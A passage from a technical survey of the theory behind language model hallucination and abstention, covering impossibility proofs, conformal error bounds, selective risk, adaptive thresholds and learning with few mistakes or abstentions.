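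Ravikumar also cites a 2025 index that deducts a point for each error. Only three of 36 models scored above zero on it. In the October 2026 figures from the second section, the leading models score around 50 on a benchmark with the same penalty. The questions may differ, but models can clearly do well under this kind of grading.

### Proofs that errors are inevitable

Several papers claim that no language model can avoid false statements, however it is trained. Their proofs are correct only for particular definitions of an error, many of which do not allow for abstention.

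Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use diagonalization. They put all the models in a numbered list, with each stage of a model's training as a separate entry, and number the possible questions as well. They then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each question also differs from the answers of all earlier models on the list, every model is wrong infinitely often.

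In this proof, each question has exactly one correct output, and any other output, including "I don't know", is an error. If abstention didn't count as an error, a model that always abstains would be a counterexample. The proof also defines the facts based on the models' answers, so it shows that all the models err in some possible world, but not that they err in ours.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) allows several acceptable answers to each question. It proves that for some choice of acceptable answers, every model errs on infinitely many inputs. That choice can't include "I don't know" for every question, for the same reason as before. Infinitely many errors can still be extremely rare. A system that failed only on questions longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many inputs, but hardly any user would encounter an error.

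*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) calls false statements mathematically inevitable. One of its proofs uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If a model made only finitely many errors on such questions, someone could correct them with a table, and the model and table together would solve the halting problem. The model must therefore make infinitely many errors.

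But Mohsin and colleagues' model has to answer "yes" or "no" every time. They treat refusing to answer as a separate failure, incompleteness. A system that was allowed to abstain could run each program for a million steps, answer "it stops" if the program has stopped by then, and otherwise say "I don't know". It would never be wrong, and it would answer correctly for infinitely many programs.

*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) makes the same general objection, that models could avoid many supposedly inevitable errors by answering "I don't know".

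A theorem by Bastounis and colleagues (2024) explicitly covers abstention. According to Ravikumar, it shows that a system that always answers, and that treats differently worded versions of a question consistently, must err infinitely often on some classes of problems, even in basic arithmetic. To avoid errors, a system must in effect compute when to say "I don't know". Ravikumar notes that Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that an ordinary confidence threshold does this.

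### What an error-free program cannot cover

In *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, Imamura (2026) asks which questions a computer program can be guaranteed to answer if it may abstain but is never wrong. He considers two sets of questions, one with "yes" answers and one with "no" answers. The sets are computably inseparable, which means that no program that always finishes can accept everything in the first set and reject everything in the second. Imamura proves that a program that always finishes and is never wrong must abstain on at least one question in these sets.

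Suppose such a program exists. The set of questions to which it answers "yes" contains the entire first set and nothing from the second. Running the program is enough to check whether a question belongs to this set, so the program separates two inseparable sets, which is a contradiction.

A standard example with computer programs shows why some sets are inseparable. Let D be a system that always answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know" in finite time. Let P be a program that runs D on the question "Does P stop with output 0?", which is possible because programs can refer to their own code. P then outputs 1 if D answers "yes", and 0 otherwise.

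- If D answers "yes", P outputs 1, so D is wrong.
- If D answers "no", P outputs 0, so D is wrong again.
- If D answers "I don't know", P outputs 0, so D has abstained on a question whose answer is "yes".

So an error-free D must abstain, although anyone can find the answer by running P. A new system could store this answer in a table, but a different program would defeat the new system in the same way.

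Imamura's own example comes from logic and uses a consistent formal theory to which Gödel's incompleteness theorem applies, such as the usual axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers. One set contains the sentences the axioms prove, and the other contains those they refute. No program that always finishes can answer "yes" to all the provable sentences and "no" to all the refutable ones, even if it may abstain on sentences the axioms leave open. Unlike the limit for birthdays, this one doesn't come from missing data, because the axioms already determine every answer the program has to give.

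If the program needn't always finish, it can cover both sets. It lists all possible proofs one by one and answers when it finds a proof of the sentence or of its negation. If neither exists, it runs forever. A real system has to stop at some point, so it will say "I don't know" about some sentences that have very long proofs. Imamura shows that even programs that may run forever fail on harder pairs of sets.

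The theorem doesn't establish how many questions an error-free program must leave unanswered, or whether people are likely to ask them. Some areas have no such limit. For example, algorithms can decide every statement about whole numbers that uses only addition, and every statement in elementary algebra over the real numbers. Computability theory therefore doesn't rule out an error-free system that answers most ordinary questions. The more immediate obstacle is that nobody knows how to check ordinary answers reliably.

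### Detecting errors requires labelled errors

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) examines when a second program can detect a model's errors. This detector is given a list of candidates for the set of all true statements. It then receives true statements one at a time, in an order that an adversary chooses, and can check whether the model would produce any given statement. After each true statement it receives, it outputs a guess about whether the model ever produces a falsehood. It succeeds if its guesses are correct from some point on.

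Karbasi and colleagues prove that this is possible exactly when the detector could eventually identify the correct candidate from true statements alone. It can't do that for most collections of candidates.

For example, suppose a model labels every plant in an endless catalogue as edible. Either all of them are edible, or only the first n are, for some unknown n. The detector receives only examples of edible plants, which can rule out a candidate set that is too small but not one that is too large. The adversary shows plants 1, 2, 3 and so on until the detector judges the model right, as it must if all the plants are edible. The adversary then repeats the plants already shown until the detector reverses its verdict, as it must if no others are edible. By continuing in this way, the adversary can eventually show every plant while the detector keeps changing its verdict.

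Labelling errors makes detection possible for every countable list of candidates. The detector receives every possible statement, labelled true or false. It classifies the model as error-free until it receives a false statement that the model would produce. If such a statement exists, the detector eventually receives it.

A KWIK learner also receives labels that can be negative, but each one follows an abstention and gives the answer for the input on which the remaining hypotheses disagreed. Karbasi and colleagues' detector receives labels in whatever order the adversary chooses. Unlike a KWIK learner, it may be wrong while it learns. It can approve a faulty model for any finite length of time, and its approval can never be confirmed as final. It also judges the model as a whole rather than individual answers. How many labelled errors a detector needs in practice remains an open question.

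Producing true statements is easier than checking someone else's. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) explain in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* that, for any countable list of candidates, an algorithm that sees only true examples can eventually produce new true statements without further errors. It can even cover half of all true statements in a certain sense, the best possible guarantee. For some uncountable collections, Panigrahi and colleagues show that errors must continue at a fixed rate forever. An algorithm of this kind also chooses what to say, while a chatbot has to respond to the questions it gets.

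### Releasing only checked proofs

In mathematics, a program can check answers without needing labelled errors. A formal proof checker, such as the core of Lean, verifies that each step of a proof follows from stated axioms by fixed rules. A system can let a language model propose any number of proofs, release only those the checker accepts, and output "I don't know" if none passes within a time limit.

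The guarantee doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. If 999 attempts fail and the next one passes, the accepted proof is as valid as if it had come first. In the previous section, searching longer for a high confidence score produced more errors. With a correct checker, searching longer only increases coverage, but if the checker is faulty, the search could also find a bug in it.

This certainty covers only what follows from the axioms. No proof from the axioms of arithmetic can establish whether two medicines interact. Developers could add medical facts as axioms, but an error in one of them would carry over into checked answers. If two axioms contradict each other, the checker will accept a proof of any statement.

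The formal statement can also differ from what the user meant. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts lists, but the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and the checker will accept a proof that it does. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Conventions can cause similar problems. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a theorem that looks familiar may not mean what it appears to.

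If a language model translates the user's question into a formal statement, the translation may be wrong. The checker can't catch the mistake, because it checks the proof only against the formal statement. Releasing only proved answers can make this worse, since a mistranslated statement may be much easier to prove. Suppose a model translates 90 out of 100 hard questions correctly and the system finds proofs for 5% of these, or 4.5 on average. If half of the 10 mistranslated statements are trivial to prove, the system also releases 5 proofs of the wrong statement. More than half of its released answers would then fail to answer the user's question, although every proof is valid. A person can prevent this by reading the formal statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof, but the guarantee then depends on that person noticing any mistranslation.

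## What error rates can be guaranteed for a language model?

A proof checker can establish that a single answer is right, but most questions people ask a language model have no such checker. For these, developers can grade a sample of answers and use statistics to limit how often the system will be wrong later. The resulting bounds hold even if the confidence score is poor and the hypothesis class is unknown, but they don't guarantee that any single answer is right. Most also assume exchangeability, which means that reordering the graded and new questions together would not change their joint probability.

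### From graded answers to a threshold

A conformal method uses graded answers to set a threshold with a proved error bound. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues applied this method to abstention in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024). Suppose developers want a joint error rate of at most 5% and have 999 questions with known answers.

1. The model answers all 999 questions. Each answer gets a confidence score, and a grader marks it right or wrong.
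2. The developers start with a threshold so high that the system releases nothing, then lower it gradually. This releases more and more answers, some of them wrong.
3. They choose the lowest threshold that releases at most 49 wrong answers.

With n graded questions and a limit of α, the rule is to choose the lowest threshold for which

(wrong answers released + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the system gets the new question wrong.

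If the new question were graded too, the developers could pick the lowest threshold that releases at most 50 wrong answers among all 1,000. By exchangeability, the new question is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so it would have at most a 5% chance of being one of those released wrong answers. The developers' real threshold releases at most 49 wrong answers among the 999 graded questions, and therefore at most 50 among the 1,000, so it is at least as strict. A stricter threshold never releases an answer that a looser one withholds, so the chance of releasing a wrong answer to the new question is still at most 5%.

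The proof holds for any confidence score, even a random number, but with a random score the system would have to withhold right and wrong answers at the same rate. If the model gets 30% of questions wrong, it could then answer only about a sixth of all questions.

The 5% is an average over all the sets of 999 questions developers might have drawn. For any one set, the true rate is typically about 0.7 percentage points above or below 5%. To be 95% confident that their particular threshold keeps the rate below 5%, developers can allow only about 38 wrong answers in the sample instead of 49.

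Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the method on Gemini Pro, a Google model from 2023. Their score estimated how many of ten other sampled answers agreed with the main one. One test used puzzles about when someone could have visited a place, with a 10% limit on the joint error rate. With 3,200 graded questions, the joint error rate was 8.2% and the system abstained on 11.7% of questions. With only 15, it abstained on about half.

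One variant that should have stayed within the 10% limit with 95% confidence had an average joint error rate of 11.4% with 300 graded questions, which suggests that the implementation didn't match the theory. The grading was also imperfect, because the same language model judged whether the long answers matched the reference. After checking 100 of these judgements by hand, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues estimated that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher than the measured one. If the measured error rate is bounded at 10%, the true rate may therefore be as high as 15%.

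### Why a joint bound can hide unreliable answers

A user who receives an answer cares about the selective risk, which is the joint error rate divided by coverage. The same joint limit of 5% allows very different selective risks:

| Coverage | Highest selective risk under a 5% joint limit |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 5% | 100% |

For Gemini Pro on the puzzles, the joint error rate (8.2%) was close to the selective risk (9.3%) because coverage was 88.3%. The two rates differ most on hard questions, where a cautious system answers few. In the test by Terven and colleagues, the stricter learned selector answered only 4% of the NQ-Open questions. A third of those answers were wrong, but the joint error rate was about 1.4%, so the selector would easily have met a 5% joint limit.

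Selective risk is harder to bound because it doesn't always fall when the threshold rises. If a higher threshold removes mostly right answers, the share of wrong answers among the rest goes up. The proof above assumes that raising the threshold never increases the risk, so it fails in that case.

### Deleting doubtful claims

A long answer often contains both true and false claims, so withholding all of it also withholds the true ones. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) delete the doubtful claims and release the rest. They guarantee with probability at least 1 − α that the released text contains no false claim, on average over exchangeable questions.

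GPT-4 splits each answer into claims. It then writes five new answers to the same question, and a claim's score is the number of new answers that contain it. For each graded answer, the developers find the lowest score threshold that deletes every false claim. They sort these thresholds from lowest to highest and pick the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of graded answers and α is the error rate they allow. With 50 graded answers and α = 20%, this is the 41st smallest. The lowest safe threshold for a new answer is equally likely to fall at any of 51 positions, so the chosen threshold is high enough to delete all its false claims with probability at least 41/51, or 80.4%. A threshold that deletes every claim is always safe, and amounts to abstaining.

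In one example, GPT-4 wrote a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy. The method deleted his date and place of birth and a claim about three award nominations, but kept the claims about his career at The Globe and Mail and his teaching.

Before any claims were deleted, only about 30% of GPT-4's biographies were free of false claims. The method raised this to 80% by deleting around half of the claims. It also raised the share of error-free answers from 78% to 93% on questions that people had typed into Google, and from 75% to 95% on mathematics problems. Mohri and Hashimoto graded only 50 answers from each dataset. When they repeatedly calibrated on half of these and tested on the other half, the share of error-free answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. A developer who aims for 80% with so few examples could easily end up with 70%.

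The guarantee also treats claims one at a time. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) restates the criterion as requiring that the facts imply each remaining claim. Removing a doubtful middle step from a mathematical solution can leave only true lines, which meet this criterion, but the solution no longer shows why the result follows.

*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) found that the method's guarantee was less reliable for people the training data probably covered poorly. This is the weakness of averages discussed earlier, and it affects the cases where users most need protection. The method also deleted too many claims. On medical questions, with a 90% guarantee, it kept an average of 24% of them. Learning the best combination of four scores raised this to 39%.

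To keep more of the text, Cherian and colleagues let the guarantee vary. For each question, their method picks a probability that should allow the system to keep at least 70% of the claims, then reports this probability with the answer. When GPT-3.5 answered a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, the method had to delete almost everything to give a 90% guarantee, but could keep nearly the whole answer with a 63% guarantee.

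The reported probabilities are calibrated within groups that developers list in advance, such as areas of medicine. Among answers in a group with a reported probability between 70% and 80%, between 70% and 80% contain no false claims. In the tests, most reported probabilities were between 50% and 85%. Cherian and colleagues' method gives users more text and a calibrated estimate of its reliability, but the vaccine answer still has a 37% chance of containing an error.

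### Certifying the selective risk

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, bound the selective risk directly. Their method, published in July 2026, promises with confidence 1 − δ that at most a share α of the released answers will be wrong. The steps are as follows:

1. Before looking at any grades, the developers list K candidate thresholds.
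2. For each candidate, they count how many graded answers it releases and how many of those are wrong.
3. From these two counts, they compute an upper bound on the true selective risk. The Clopper–Pearson bound, for example, is the highest error rate at which so few errors would still occur with probability δ/K.
4. They choose the threshold with the highest coverage among those whose upper bound is at most α. If there is none, the method reports that it can't meet the limit.

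If developers try 100 thresholds and keep the one with the best result, it may look good only by luck. Dividing δ by K, the number of thresholds tried, corrects for this. To certify a selective risk of 5% with 95% confidence, a single threshold chosen in advance needs 59 released answers without an error, while a threshold picked from 100 candidates needs 149.

Dong and Shinnou tested seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on TriviaQA, using semantic entropy as the score. They repeated each test on 100 random splits of the data. With a limit of 5% on selective risk and the Clopper–Pearson bound, average coverage ranged from 24% to 72% across models. Measured selective risk was between 3.7% and 4.2% for six of the models. For the seventh, Vicuna 7B, the method found no acceptable threshold in 99 of the 100 splits. With a limit of 10%, the method always found a threshold, and coverage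 ranged from 52% to almost 100%.

These coverage figures partly depend on lenient grading. Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as correct if a program rated it sufficiently similar to the reference, and by this standard Qwen2.5-14B was wrong on only 8.8% of TriviaQA questions without abstaining. Terven and colleagues required a match with a listed answer, and in their study a newer Qwen model of the same size was wrong on 11% of the questions it answered, even when it answered only a fifth of them. The models and questions differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the grading.

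The experiments also depart from the theorem. Dong and Shinnou used every score in the graded data as a candidate threshold and did not divide δ by K. They justify this with a procedure that tests thresholds in a fixed order. That procedure has to stop at the first failure, but their published algorithm continues through the whole list. The proved guarantee therefore doesn't cover the reported results, although most of them stayed within the limits.

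Even when the theorem applies, a threshold deserves less trust if the method rarely finds one. The guarantee counts finding no acceptable threshold as a success, so if a method finds one in only 4% of attempts, all of those thresholds could exceed the risk limit without violating a 95% guarantee. There is a hint of this in the results for Vicuna 13B on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. The method found a threshold for the 5% limit in only 14 of 100 splits, and the average selective risk in those splits was 5.5%. A developer who keeps drawing new calibration data until the method returns a threshold will tend to select thresholds that exceed the limit.

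### Separate limits for wrong answers and unanswerable questions

A system can also err by answering a question that has no answer, and an ordinary confidence score is poor at preventing this. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) sorted questions into those a model answers correctly, those it answers wrongly although an answer exists, and those that have no answer. In five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, confidence was higher for correct answers but about equally low for the other two groups. A probe on the hidden activations separated answerable from unanswerable questions but hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

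Wagner therefore set a threshold for each signal and released an answer only if it passed both. The system was allowed to answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and to release at most 50% of its wrong answers to answerable ones. Clopper–Pearson bounds computed on separate data had to confirm both limits with an overall confidence of 90%.

With Llama 3.1 8B, the two thresholds met both limits and released 75% of the model's correct answers. A single confidence threshold that met the same limits released 31%, because it had to be very strict to keep out the unanswerable questions. Combining both signals into one score released 81% but didn't control the two risks separately. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the single confidence threshold failed to meet the limits, while the two thresholds met them and released 47%.

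The test behind these percentages contained only 16 correct answers from Llama, so 75% and 31% represent 12 and 5 answers. Wagner repeated the procedure on 100 random splits. Llama met both limits in 68 of them and released an average of 59% of its correct answers, so the 75% was partly luck. The smallest model met both limits in only 18 splits. When a model did meet the limits, it rarely broke them on new data.

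The 50% limit is also much weaker than a limit on selective risk. Llama answered 42% of the answerable questions correctly. Out of 100 such questions, releasing 75% of the correct answers gives about 32, and the limit allows 29 wrong ones, so nearly half of the released answers could be wrong. In the certification data, the system released only 3 of 18 wrong answers, but 18 cases are too few to support a strict limit. No model met a wrong-answer limit below 50%.

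Unanswerable questions are also harder to recognise when they come from real users. SelfAware, the benchmark for these tests, draws its answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources, and a simple classifier can separate most of them using only the words of the question. Wagner also used CREPE, a set of Reddit questions, some of which rest on a false premise. Four of the five models met a 15% limit on answering questions with false premises, but answered only 9% to 25% of the sound questions.

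### How many graded answers a guarantee takes

However good a model is, the number of graded answers limits how low an error rate developers can certify. If n independent answers contain no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 5%, or about 3/n. The earlier figure of 29 answers for a 10% limit comes from the same calculation.

For 500 answers without an error, the bound is 0.6%. A system that passes this test could still make about 6,000 errors in a million answers. Stricter limits need far more data:

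| Certified selective risk | Answers needed if none is wrong | Answers needed if one is wrong | Errors still allowed per million answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,000 | 100 |

These numbers are for released answers and apply only if the developers fixed the threshold beforehand. If the system answers a fifth of the questions, the developers need about 150,000 questions to get 30,000 answers. The grading must also be extremely accurate. If graders wrongly reject one correct answer in 1,000, a perfect system will appear to make about 30 errors in 30,000 answers, and the developers can't certify an error rate of 0.01%. If graders overlook half of the real errors, the true error rate may be twice the certified one.

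No finite number of correct answers can prove that a model's error rate is zero. After n correct answers, a true error rate slightly below 3/n is still compatible with the data, because a model with that rate would answer all n questions correctly more than 5% of the time.

A language model would need an error rate below about 0.05/T to match a KWIK learner with δ = 0.05 over T further answers. Certifying that rate with 95% confidence would take about 58T graded answers with no errors, so developers would have to grade 58 million answers to cover the next million. The guarantee would still hold only for questions like the graded ones. A KWIK learner doesn't need this grading, but only because its guarantee assumes realizability.

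### Correcting for a known change in the questions

All of these bounds can fail when users start asking different questions, as the earlier measurements showed. If developers know exactly how the mix of questions has changed, they can correct for it by giving more weight to graded questions of the kinds that have become more common.

In the earlier hospital example, the system got every drug interaction question wrong, and these questions rose from 10% of the total to half. Common facts made up the rest. Each graded drug answer should now count 0.5/0.1 = 5 times, and each common fact 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 times. In a sample of 1,000 graded answers, the 100 drug errors then have a weight of 500 out of 1,000. This raises the estimated joint error rate without abstention from 10% to 50%, the hospital's actual rate.

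The conformal rule stays almost the same. Developers add the weights of the wrong answers released to the weight of the new question, then divide by the total weight. The threshold must keep this share at or below α. Because the weights are unequal, the 1,000 graded answers are only about as informative as 360 from the hospital itself, according to the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw².

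This correction works only if the right answers haven't changed and every kind of new question also occurs in the graded data, since no weight can make up for missing examples. Developers also have to know the weights, which is easy with two labeled kinds of question, but real questions don't come with such labels. Developers would instead train a classifier to tell old questions from new ones and compute the weights from its output. Any mistake in these weights makes the bound less reliable.

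### Adjusting the threshold after every answer

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, drops exchangeability altogether. It changes the threshold in response to errors as they occur. A version for abstention sets

τₜ₊₁ = τₜ + η(eₜ − α),

where eₜ is 1 if the system released a wrong answer in round t and 0 otherwise, and η controls the size of the steps. With α = 5% and η = 0.05, each error raises the threshold by 0.0475, and each round without an error lowers it by 0.0025.

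The proof takes two lines. Adding up the changes over T rounds gives

total errors − αT = (τ_T₊₁ − τ₁)/η.

If confidence scores lie between 0 and 1, the system releases nothing when the threshold is above 1, so the threshold can't rise above 1 + η. If the threshold starts at 0, the average joint error rate over T rounds is therefore at most α + (1 + η)/(ηT), which is 5.21% after 10,000 rounds. This bound holds even if an adversary chooses every question.

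The method needs feedback on whether each released answer was correct but needs none after an abstention, whereas KWIK gives the learner feedback only when it abstains.

A guarantee on the long-run average error rate doesn't limit when the errors happen. Suppose the system answers 9,500 questions correctly, which lowers its threshold from 0 to −23.75. If the next 500 answers are all wrong, the system releases every one of them as the threshold rises back to exactly 0. The joint error rate over the 10,000 rounds is the guaranteed 5%, but everyone who asked one of the last 500 questions got a wrong answer.

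Developers can shorten such streaks by not letting the threshold fall below 0, and the upper bound still holds. If an adversary then asks only questions that the model answers wrongly with confidence 1, the system can release at most 22 wrong answers in a row before it starts to abstain. After that, each abstention lowers the threshold slightly, and the system can release another wrong answer about once every 20 questions. The joint error rate stays close to 5%, even though every answer the system gives is wrong.

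### Choosing among abstention rules against an adversary

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) instead bounds the long-run selective risk, which rules out that outcome. In its setting, an adversary chooses each question after seeing the system's earlier decisions, and the only feedback, such as a user's thumbs up or down, is whether a released answer was right.

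The finite class H in their method contains abstention rules rather than possible answers. Each rule is a threshold, and the experiments used 1,000 of them, evenly spaced from 0 to 1. In each round, the method picks a threshold at random, favouring those that have done well so far. It penalises wrong answers heavily and abstentions lightly.

One piece of feedback helps to evaluate many thresholds. If an answer with a confidence score of 0.8 is wrong, the method would also have released it under any other threshold up to 0.8, so it can penalise all of those thresholds. If the method abstains on an answer with this score, it would also have abstained under any other threshold above 0.8.

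Unlike a KWIK learner, this method doesn't need realizability. Scores are always below 1, so a system with a threshold of 1 always abstains and never errs. The class of thresholds therefore always contains one that meets the error limit, and the method can fall back on it if the others do badly. But choosing a threshold only sets how cautious the system is and gives it no information about what is true.

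The proved bound on how far the selective risk can exceed the limit shrinks slowly, in proportion to √(ln|H|/T), where |H| is the number of thresholds and T is the number of questions. For 1,000 thresholds, 30,000 questions and 95% confidence, the bound is about 7.5 percentage points if the system answers almost everything, and higher if it often abstains. Bringing it below 1 point takes about 1.7 million questions.

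In experiments the method did much better than this worst case. Lee and colleagues had one model choose questions to make GPT-5.4 fail. That model first chose only hard questions, but the system abstained more often in response. It then mixed hard questions on which GPT-5.4 was overconfident with easy ones on which it was underconfident. The selective risk still stayed below the limit of 20% over 15,000 questions. In simulated conversations about short texts, abstention lowered the selective risk from 19% to about 11%, just above the limit of 10%. However, a smaller model provided the feedback, and real users would often fail to notice an error.

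Errors also clustered by subject. Another test used streams of 60,000 questions that mixed TriviaQA with Natural Questions, the source of the NQ-Open questions, again with a limit of 10%. When 40% of the questions came from Natural Questions, in random order, GPT-5.4's overall selective risk was 8.7%. But across the mixtures, about 16% to 21% of the answers to Natural Questions were wrong, compared with 5% to 7% for TriviaQA. Lee and colleagues point out that their guarantee covers only the stream as a whole. In the 40% mixture, the many correct trivia answers offset the errors on the harder questions, but when Natural Questions made up 80% of a randomly ordered stream, the overall selective risk rose to 13.8%.

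## What can be guaranteed on arbitrary inputs when the hypothesis class is known?

The adaptive methods at the end of the previous section withstand an adversary by changing how cautious the system is, without using knowledge of what is true. A learner that knows a hypothesis class H containing the true function can use labels to rule out wrong hypotheses, as a KWIK learner does. But KWIK's ban on errors often forces the learner to abstain an enormous number of times. Several lines of work still assume a known class and allow arbitrary inputs, but relax the ban.

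### Allowing a few mistakes

Sayedi and colleagues let the learner make up to k mistakes and ask how few abstentions it then needs. An adversary still picks the inputs, but the learner sees the correct label after every round, including after a mistake.

For k = 1, the algorithm counts how many hypotheses in the version space support each of the two possible answers. If fewer than √|H| support the less popular answer, it gives the more popular one; otherwise, it abstains.

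With a million hypotheses, the cut-off is 1,000. Each abstention removes at least 1,000 hypotheses, whichever answer is correct, so the algorithm abstains at most 1,000 times before its first mistake. A mistake means that the less popular answer was correct, which leaves fewer than 1,000 hypotheses. The algorithm then switches to enumeration and abstains fewer than 1,000 more times. In total it abstains at most 2,000 times, compared with 999,999 for a learner that is not allowed any mistakes.

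A cut-off that falls over time does slightly better. With B abstentions left, the algorithm can risk a mistake that leaves about B hypotheses, because the remaining abstentions are enough for enumeration to handle them. It therefore starts the cut-off at about B and lowers it by one after each abstention. The abstentions remove about B + (B − 1) + … + 1, or B²/2, hypotheses. Setting this equal to |H| gives B = √(2|H|), or about 1,414 for a million hypotheses.

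For larger k, the cut-off starts at |H|^(k/(k+1)). The algorithm can abstain at most |H|^(1/(k+1)) times before the first mistake, and that mistake leaves at most |H|^(k/(k+1)) hypotheses. Repeating the calculation with k − 1 mistakes left gives |H|^(1/(k+1)) again, and so on for k + 1 stages. The total number of abstentions is therefore at most

(k + 1)·|H|^(1/(k+1)).

| Mistakes allowed | Most abstentions for a million hypotheses |
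|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | about 1,414 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 20 | 0 |

The last row is plain majority voting, which halves the version space with each mistake. Almost all of the saving comes from the first mistake.

Counting hypotheses one by one is impractical for large classes, but some classes allow a shortcut. Suppose a medicine is unsafe for anyone who has at least one condition on a certain list, and a system must learn which of 20 conditions are on it. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible lists. By the pairing argument from the first section, an adversary can force a KWIK learner to abstain at least 1,023 times. An algorithm by Sayedi and colleagues sorts the conditions into dangerous, harmless and undecided, and starts with all of them undecided. It answers "unsafe" if the patient has a condition known to be dangerous, and "safe" if all the patient's conditions are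 known to be harmless. In the remaining cases, the answer depends on the undecided conditions:

- If the patient has exactly one, the algorithm abstains, and the label settles that condition.
- If the patient has two or more, the algorithm answers "unsafe". If this is wrong, all of them must be harmless, so the mistake settles at least two conditions.

If the learner makes M mistakes, it abstains at most 20 − 2M times. It therefore makes at most ten mistakes, all of which are false alarms.

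The general bound depends only on the number of hypotheses, so it can be much too high for a particular class. With singletons, for example, a learner allowed one mistake never needs to abstain. The exact measure is Zhang and Chaudhuri's extended Littlestone dimension, introduced in the first section. It is the largest number of rounds on which an adversary can force an abstention or a mistake from a learner that makes at most k mistakes. When the remaining hypotheses disagree about an input, the best deterministic algorithm computes this dimension for the hypotheses that each possible outcome would leave, then picks the output with the best worst case.

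Zhang and Chaudhuri also considered the case where the true function is outside H but differs from some hypothesis in H on at most l inputs. For some classes, any learner that abstains only finitely often must make at least l mistakes. Suppose, for example, that only one hypothesis is left and it has one exception somewhere. Any new input could be the exception, so the learner must either abstain on new inputs forever or risk a mistake.

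### Few errors on any test inputs, few abstentions on familiar ones

For thresholds on the real line, an adversary can force endless abstentions even from a learner that may make a few mistakes. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the learner ordinary training data first. In their model, called PQ learning, the training inputs come from a distribution P and the test inputs from a distribution Q, which can be anything. The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. It outputs a function h, along with a rule for when to abstain instead of using h. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must achieve

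P(abstaining on an input from P) + P(answering an input from Q wrongly) ≤ ε.

The second term is the joint error rate on the test inputs. The definition doesn't limit abstention on Q directly, because the training data may contain no information about any of the inputs in Q. For example, a system can't learn to recognise COVID-19 from lung scans taken before 2019. But if an adversary creates Q by replacing 30% of the inputs from P, the system's abstention rate on Q is at most 30 percentage points higher than its rate on P.

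Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Choose a function h in H that gives the right label for every training example.
2. Search H for a function c that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with h on many test inputs. The disagreements must make up more than a share ε of the test inputs, counting only those that the system would still answer.
3. If there is such a function, abstain from now on wherever c and h disagree, and return to step 2.
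4. If there is none, stop.

The true function f is in H and agrees with h on the training examples. If h answered more than a fraction ε of the test inputs incorrectly, f would meet the search criteria in step 2, so the algorithm would not have stopped.

Abstentions on P are also rare. The algorithm never abstains on a training input, because h and every c agree there. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. If H has a small VC dimension, an abstention region built from so few of its functions is unlikely to contain none of the n training inputs and still cover much of P.

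Unlike enumeration, Rejectron ignores disagreements that affect few test inputs. Suppose that H consists of intervals on a line, with inputs inside the interval positive and the rest negative. If all 1,000 training examples are negative, they divide the line into 1,001 gaps, and the true interval could lie in any of them. Enumeration would abstain on every new input. But a learner that can see 1,000 test inputs and tolerates 10 errors can answer "negative" everywhere except in gaps that contain more than 10 test inputs. There are at most 90 such gaps. If the true interval lies in one of the other gaps, it causes at most 10 errors.

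The learner needs the unlabelled test inputs to find out which gaps matter. If it had to fix its abstention rule before seeing them, an adversary could put them all in the true interval, just as the adversary in an earlier section repeats a single error. With the test inputs available, the guarantee holds even if the adversary chooses them knowing h, the training data and the algorithm.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the abstention rate on P is at most ε\* and the joint error rate on Q is at most 2ε\*, where

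ε\* = √(8d·ln(2n)/n) + 8·ln(16/δ)/n

and d is the VC dimension of H. For d = 10, a million labelled examples and δ = 0.05, this allows abstention on 3.4% of familiar inputs and errors on 6.8% of test inputs. The dominant term is of order √(d/n), so halving these rates takes about four times as much data. When training and test inputs come from the same distribution, the error falls in proportion to d/n, and twice as much data is enough. The slower rate is unavoidable, since Goldwasser and colleagues prove a lower bound of order √(d/n) for some classes, which holds however many unlabelled test inputs the learner has.

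The 6.8% is the share of all test inputs that Rejectron both answers and gets wrong, so if it answers only a tenth of the inputs, about two thirds of its answers could be wrong.

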